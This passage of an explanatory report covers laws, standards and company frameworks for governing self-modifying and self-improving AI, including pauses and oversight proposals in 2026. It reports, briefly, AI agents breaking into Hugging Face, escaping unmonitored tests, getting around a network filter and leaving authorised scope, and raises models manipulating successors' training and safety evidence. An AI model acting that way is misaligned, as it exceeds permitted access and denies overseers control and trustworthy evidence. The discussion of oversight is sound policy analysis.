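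SB 53 also requires covered developers to publish a report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. California doesn't test or approve the change, so the law makes developers' practices easier to see but doesn't control which versions they release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 is also aimed at frontier developers, a category that does not include a shop that builds a refund system on someone else's model.

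### Voluntary standards

Standards bodies give more general advice, which companies of any size can follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that recommends plans for monitoring a system after deployment, for recovery and for managing changes. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on how to secure AI agents and started an initiative on agent standards. This work may eventually produce more specific advice on changes that systems make to themselves, but it doesn't require anyone to test those changes.

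OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications. The list is voluntary too. One entry, on memory and context poisoning, describes the danger in the refund system's note about customers who mention a lawyer. Another covers the tools and components that an agent gets from outside. The list helps a company decide what to test, but a system can also damage itself without an attacker, as AFlow's revised graph did.

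ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to plan changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and repeat its risk assessment when it proposes a significant change. Adoption is voluntary, but a company must meet the requirements to get a certificate, and a customer can demand the certificate in a contract. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it doesn't show that anyone tested a particular version of an agent.

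The EU is also preparing harmonised standards for the AI Act. These are voluntary, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Delays in writing them were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

### The business agent that edits its own prompts

The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that most AI falls into the Act's minimal-risk category and that chatbots must disclose that they are AI. If the refund system talks to customers in the EU, the shop must therefore tell them that it is AI. The Act doesn't require the shop to test a new deciding prompt, have anyone approve it, or keep the old one.

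Such a system can also drift into a high-risk use. Suppose it learns that some staff approve large refunds faster than others, and rewrites its routing to send the faster staff most of the cases. The Act lists allocating work based on individual behaviour as a high-risk use. But it defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and these documents would still describe a refund system. Schnurr notes that a system that was never high-risk has no initial assessment to compare the new behaviour with.

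Another reason to fill the gap is that few people would go to court over a small loss, even when the total is large. A prompt that wrongly refuses $10 to each of 20,000 customers costs them $200,000, and most of them wouldn't know that the prompt had changed. Laws that depend on individual complaints are weak against such faults, and a self-modifying system can produce new ones every week.

However, the shop already has to obey consumer and data protection law, whichever version of the system made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket. A duty to assess each change would also be expensive. If a formal assessment cost $5,000, a change that saved the shop $50 a day would take 100 days to cover that cost. Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial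 modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. That argument is stronger for low-risk systems.

For high-risk systems, Schnurr suggests a possible compromise in which providers periodically review whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Legislators could adapt the idea for low-risk agents by requiring a reassessment of the risk category whenever the system gains a permission, a data source or a new kind of decision to make. This would catch the change in routing without requiring approval for a new closing line.

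Requiring a version history would be even easier to justify. The shop needs one for rollback anyway, and without it neither a customer nor a court can establish which prompt was in use when a claim was refused. Requiring approval for every prompt edit is much harder to justify, because many edits can do only a few dollars' worth of harm.

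## How AI developers govern self-improvement

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them set most of the limits themselves. Self-modification at these companies can go well beyond changing a prompt, because their models help produce the next model by writing code, running experiments and suggesting training methods. The new model is then the change under review, and the company's leaders approve it by deciding to train it further, use it inside the company or release it.

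The shop's safeguards are hard to apply to AI development. The shop can test a finished prompt before anyone depends on it, but a developer has to approve a long training run before the finished model exists, and its researchers may use the model well before customers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that models in heavy use inside an AI company could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If that happened, the company would have to check every model the faulty one had helped build, as the shop does with later versions after a rollback.

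### How much of the research AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. This is weak evidence of faster progress, since much of the extra code may add little. Anthropic also said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help.

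Anthropic published a more direct measure in September. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Both claims are self-reported and describe different things, so they don't show which company has automated more.

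Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports a November estimate from METR, the outside group that had helped investigate OpenAI's July incident. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and its researchers estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. If so, the pace without that greater use would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

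A doubled pace isn't necessarily a self-sustaining loop, in which each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Suppose AI cuts the time to build a new model from 12 months to six, and it then stays at six. Progress is faster but steady. If each model instead takes 80% as long to build as the one before, the times are 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and even an endless series of models would take only

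6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

In practice, experiments and training runs need chips, electricity and time, so the intervals can't shrink forever. METR's finding fits either pattern, because one doubling doesn't show whether another will follow.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on November 30 that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention but could be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, To Vima reports. Even if LeCun is right, developers need rules for AI-assisted research, because AI could speed up research considerably without matching people at everything.

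### What the three frameworks measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. All three treat the automation of AI research as one of these capabilities.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

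OpenAI requires stronger security when a model reaches its High capability threshold. It says it will halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision.

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, has a single threshold for automated research, which its models can cross in either of two ways:

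- They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of it, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

The doubling applies to the rate of progress, not to researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If researchers write twice as much code, the gain might be much smaller than that.

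The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two thresholds. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google has revised the framework several times, so these details may have changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
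|---|---|---|---|
| Test of speed | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Twice the normal pace, observed or expected | Substantially faster than in the past |
| Test of ability | Superhuman research scientist | Replaces all of its research staff | Automates any AI research team |
| Main response | Halt development until safeguards are specified | More security, logging, audits and public reporting | More security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
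| Who decides | Leadership, with board oversight | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with the board | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed tests differ enough that two companies progressing equally fast could reach opposite conclusions. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, a company that now needs ten has doubled its pace and may have crossed Anthropic's threshold. It would have to get down to four weeks to meet OpenAI's test.

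OpenAI's speed test is also met only after progress has accelerated. A company that has sustained a fivefold pace for several months has already made more than a year's progress at the 2024 rate. The ability test could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't say how to distinguish a superhuman research scientist from a model that beats people at narrow tasks.

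### What the companies loosened and tightened

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may be less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unless others do.

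Anthropic's promise to delay development now depends largely on its competitors. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match those safeguards or wait. If the race is close and a competitor lacks strong safeguards, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

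Anthropic has also changed its threshold. In 2025 it had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped the separate threshold for entry-level research, although it covers the risk of sabotage by widely used models under another heading.

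In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI merely kept progress steady. Suppose other sources of progress slowed so much that the pace would have halved without AI, but AI kept it steady. The pace would then be twice what it would have been without AI, yet the threshold would not be met. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold.

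Other changes made Anthropic's policy stricter. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. This partly fills the gap left by rules that apply only at release. The chief executive and the safety officer still approve the reports. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the company's directors, must also approve it.

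OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework also made its release decisions depend partly on rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI says it would publicly announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Some safety experts welcomed the updated framework and others criticised it.

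In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

### The first declared crossing

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amendment to the company's share prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

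The two statements are consistent because the threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Deciding early is also sensible, because stronger security takes time to build and a company that waits for proof of acceleration has less time to prepare.

The consequences of reaching this threshold are less clear. Anthropic's plan for it includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, and AI that searches those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also includes tests of whether Claude has developed harmful tendencies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one item in October, when it met its goal of building an internal system at least as good at getting past its safeguards as the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic judged the result itself, by comparing the system with its reward programmes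 for outside testers.

The stronger obligations depend on the status of individual models. An outside review is mandatory when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic says the threshold is met based on what it expects rather than on any current model, its next report may not need that review, on a plain reading. The promise to delay could apply sooner, because it covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if Anthropic has a clear lead.

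The outside reviewers would have real independence, because they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost the whole report, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, but it doesn't have to wait for those comments before it acts. The reviewers therefore can't stop the company, though they can embarrass it by publishing their criticism.

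### Pauses in practice

Both companies stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the company's new caution to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28.

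OpenAI released Astra to selected customers even though the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company said in early August that it could not rule out capabilities at that level, and it confirmed the designation on September 1. It began offering the model two days later, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Reaching a threshold of this kind leads to more safeguards, and the company decides when those are good enough.

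Later in September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around a network filter. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer rejecting a finished candidate for safety reasons.

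OpenAI also proposed that frontier reinforcement-learning runs should require a safety case before they continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It suits these runs because the model uses tools during training, so it can do damage long before anyone considers releasing it. The safety case might include claims that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor would detect an escape in time, and that an escaped agent would find no useful credentials.

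The strength of a safety case depends heavily on how its claims combine. If safety requires all four claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the case holds with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If any one of the four would be enough to prevent harm, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 160,000. But real safeguards seldom fail independently. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during tests that its monitoring didn't cover, so two protections were missing at once.

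Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. In November it announced that it had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, The Straits Times reports. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

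These decisions are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for weeks without collapsing. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks work. The companies said they stopped because of security incidents, cyber capabilities and general caution, and none mentioned a threshold for self-improvement. Each company also decided alone when it was safe to start again.

### Proposals to slow the whole field

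In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Employees of AI companies also addressed the subject in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

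On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it sets some expectations for companies such as Meta and xAI that had said less about outside checks.

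In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei asked for legislation. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

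The proposal most relevant to self-improvement is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop later models, except for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which it may lengthen.

A waiting period limits how often one model can help to build the next. With a wait of *W* days, the number of such steps in a year can't exceed 365/*W*:

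| Waiting period | Most steps in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The limit would matter most in a runaway loop. In the earlier example, where each model took 80% as long as the one before, a 90-day wait would stop the intervals from shrinking below three months. At today's pace, a 14-day wait has much less effect. If a new model takes six months to build, the wait is about 8% of that time, and the company can use its previous model in the meantime.

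The rule would also be hard to enforce. A model that finds errors in training code makes the next model both safer and more capable, so a company could call the work safety research. And if the wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, a company could make many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait.

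### Objections from both sides

Trump rejects a general slowdown and has vowed never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the industry doesn't need one, and points out that Meta delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The best argument for this view is that a company can fix a problem in one model without delaying everyone else's useful products. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the speed of the whole field, or when a company fails to notice the problem in its model.

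Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out if it stopped being true. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

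Critics also question whether the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for slower AI development while his company, Anthropic, was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could protect its lead. That is a good reason to let someone else choose the thresholds, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic would also lose something by delaying its own model.

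### Who checks the company

Developers usually decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, even though crossing it would lose them money. According to *OpenAI's red line*, self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. Outside groups had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities and its tendency to hide its abilities. The gap matters because the evidence on self-improvement is mostly in a company's internal records, such as how long projects take and who did the work, and outsiders can't see those records without the company's help.

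Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy so far. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. METR published its finding about Anthropic's faster progress a few weeks later. But METR's evaluators have no authority to refuse a training run, and they depend on the company for continued access. According to thezvi, the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

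AI can also weaken the separation between the candidate and its judge. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, key evidence may be suspect because the models could have manipulated it. Anthropic has already used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. No sign of manipulation has emerged in those ratings, but people should check a sample of such ratings against the original records. A company could also use an older model or a competitor's model to repeat them.

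Competition makes every part of this arrangement harder to maintain. If two companies would both prefer that everyone wait three months, but each would lose customers by waiting alone, each has a reason to continue whatever the other does. Both would be better off with an enforceable agreement. The clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are an honest response to this problem, but they also let one careless company lower the standard for the others. Amodei himself says self-regulation isn't enough and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Punto Informatico notes that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass such a law, but that Trump could veto it.
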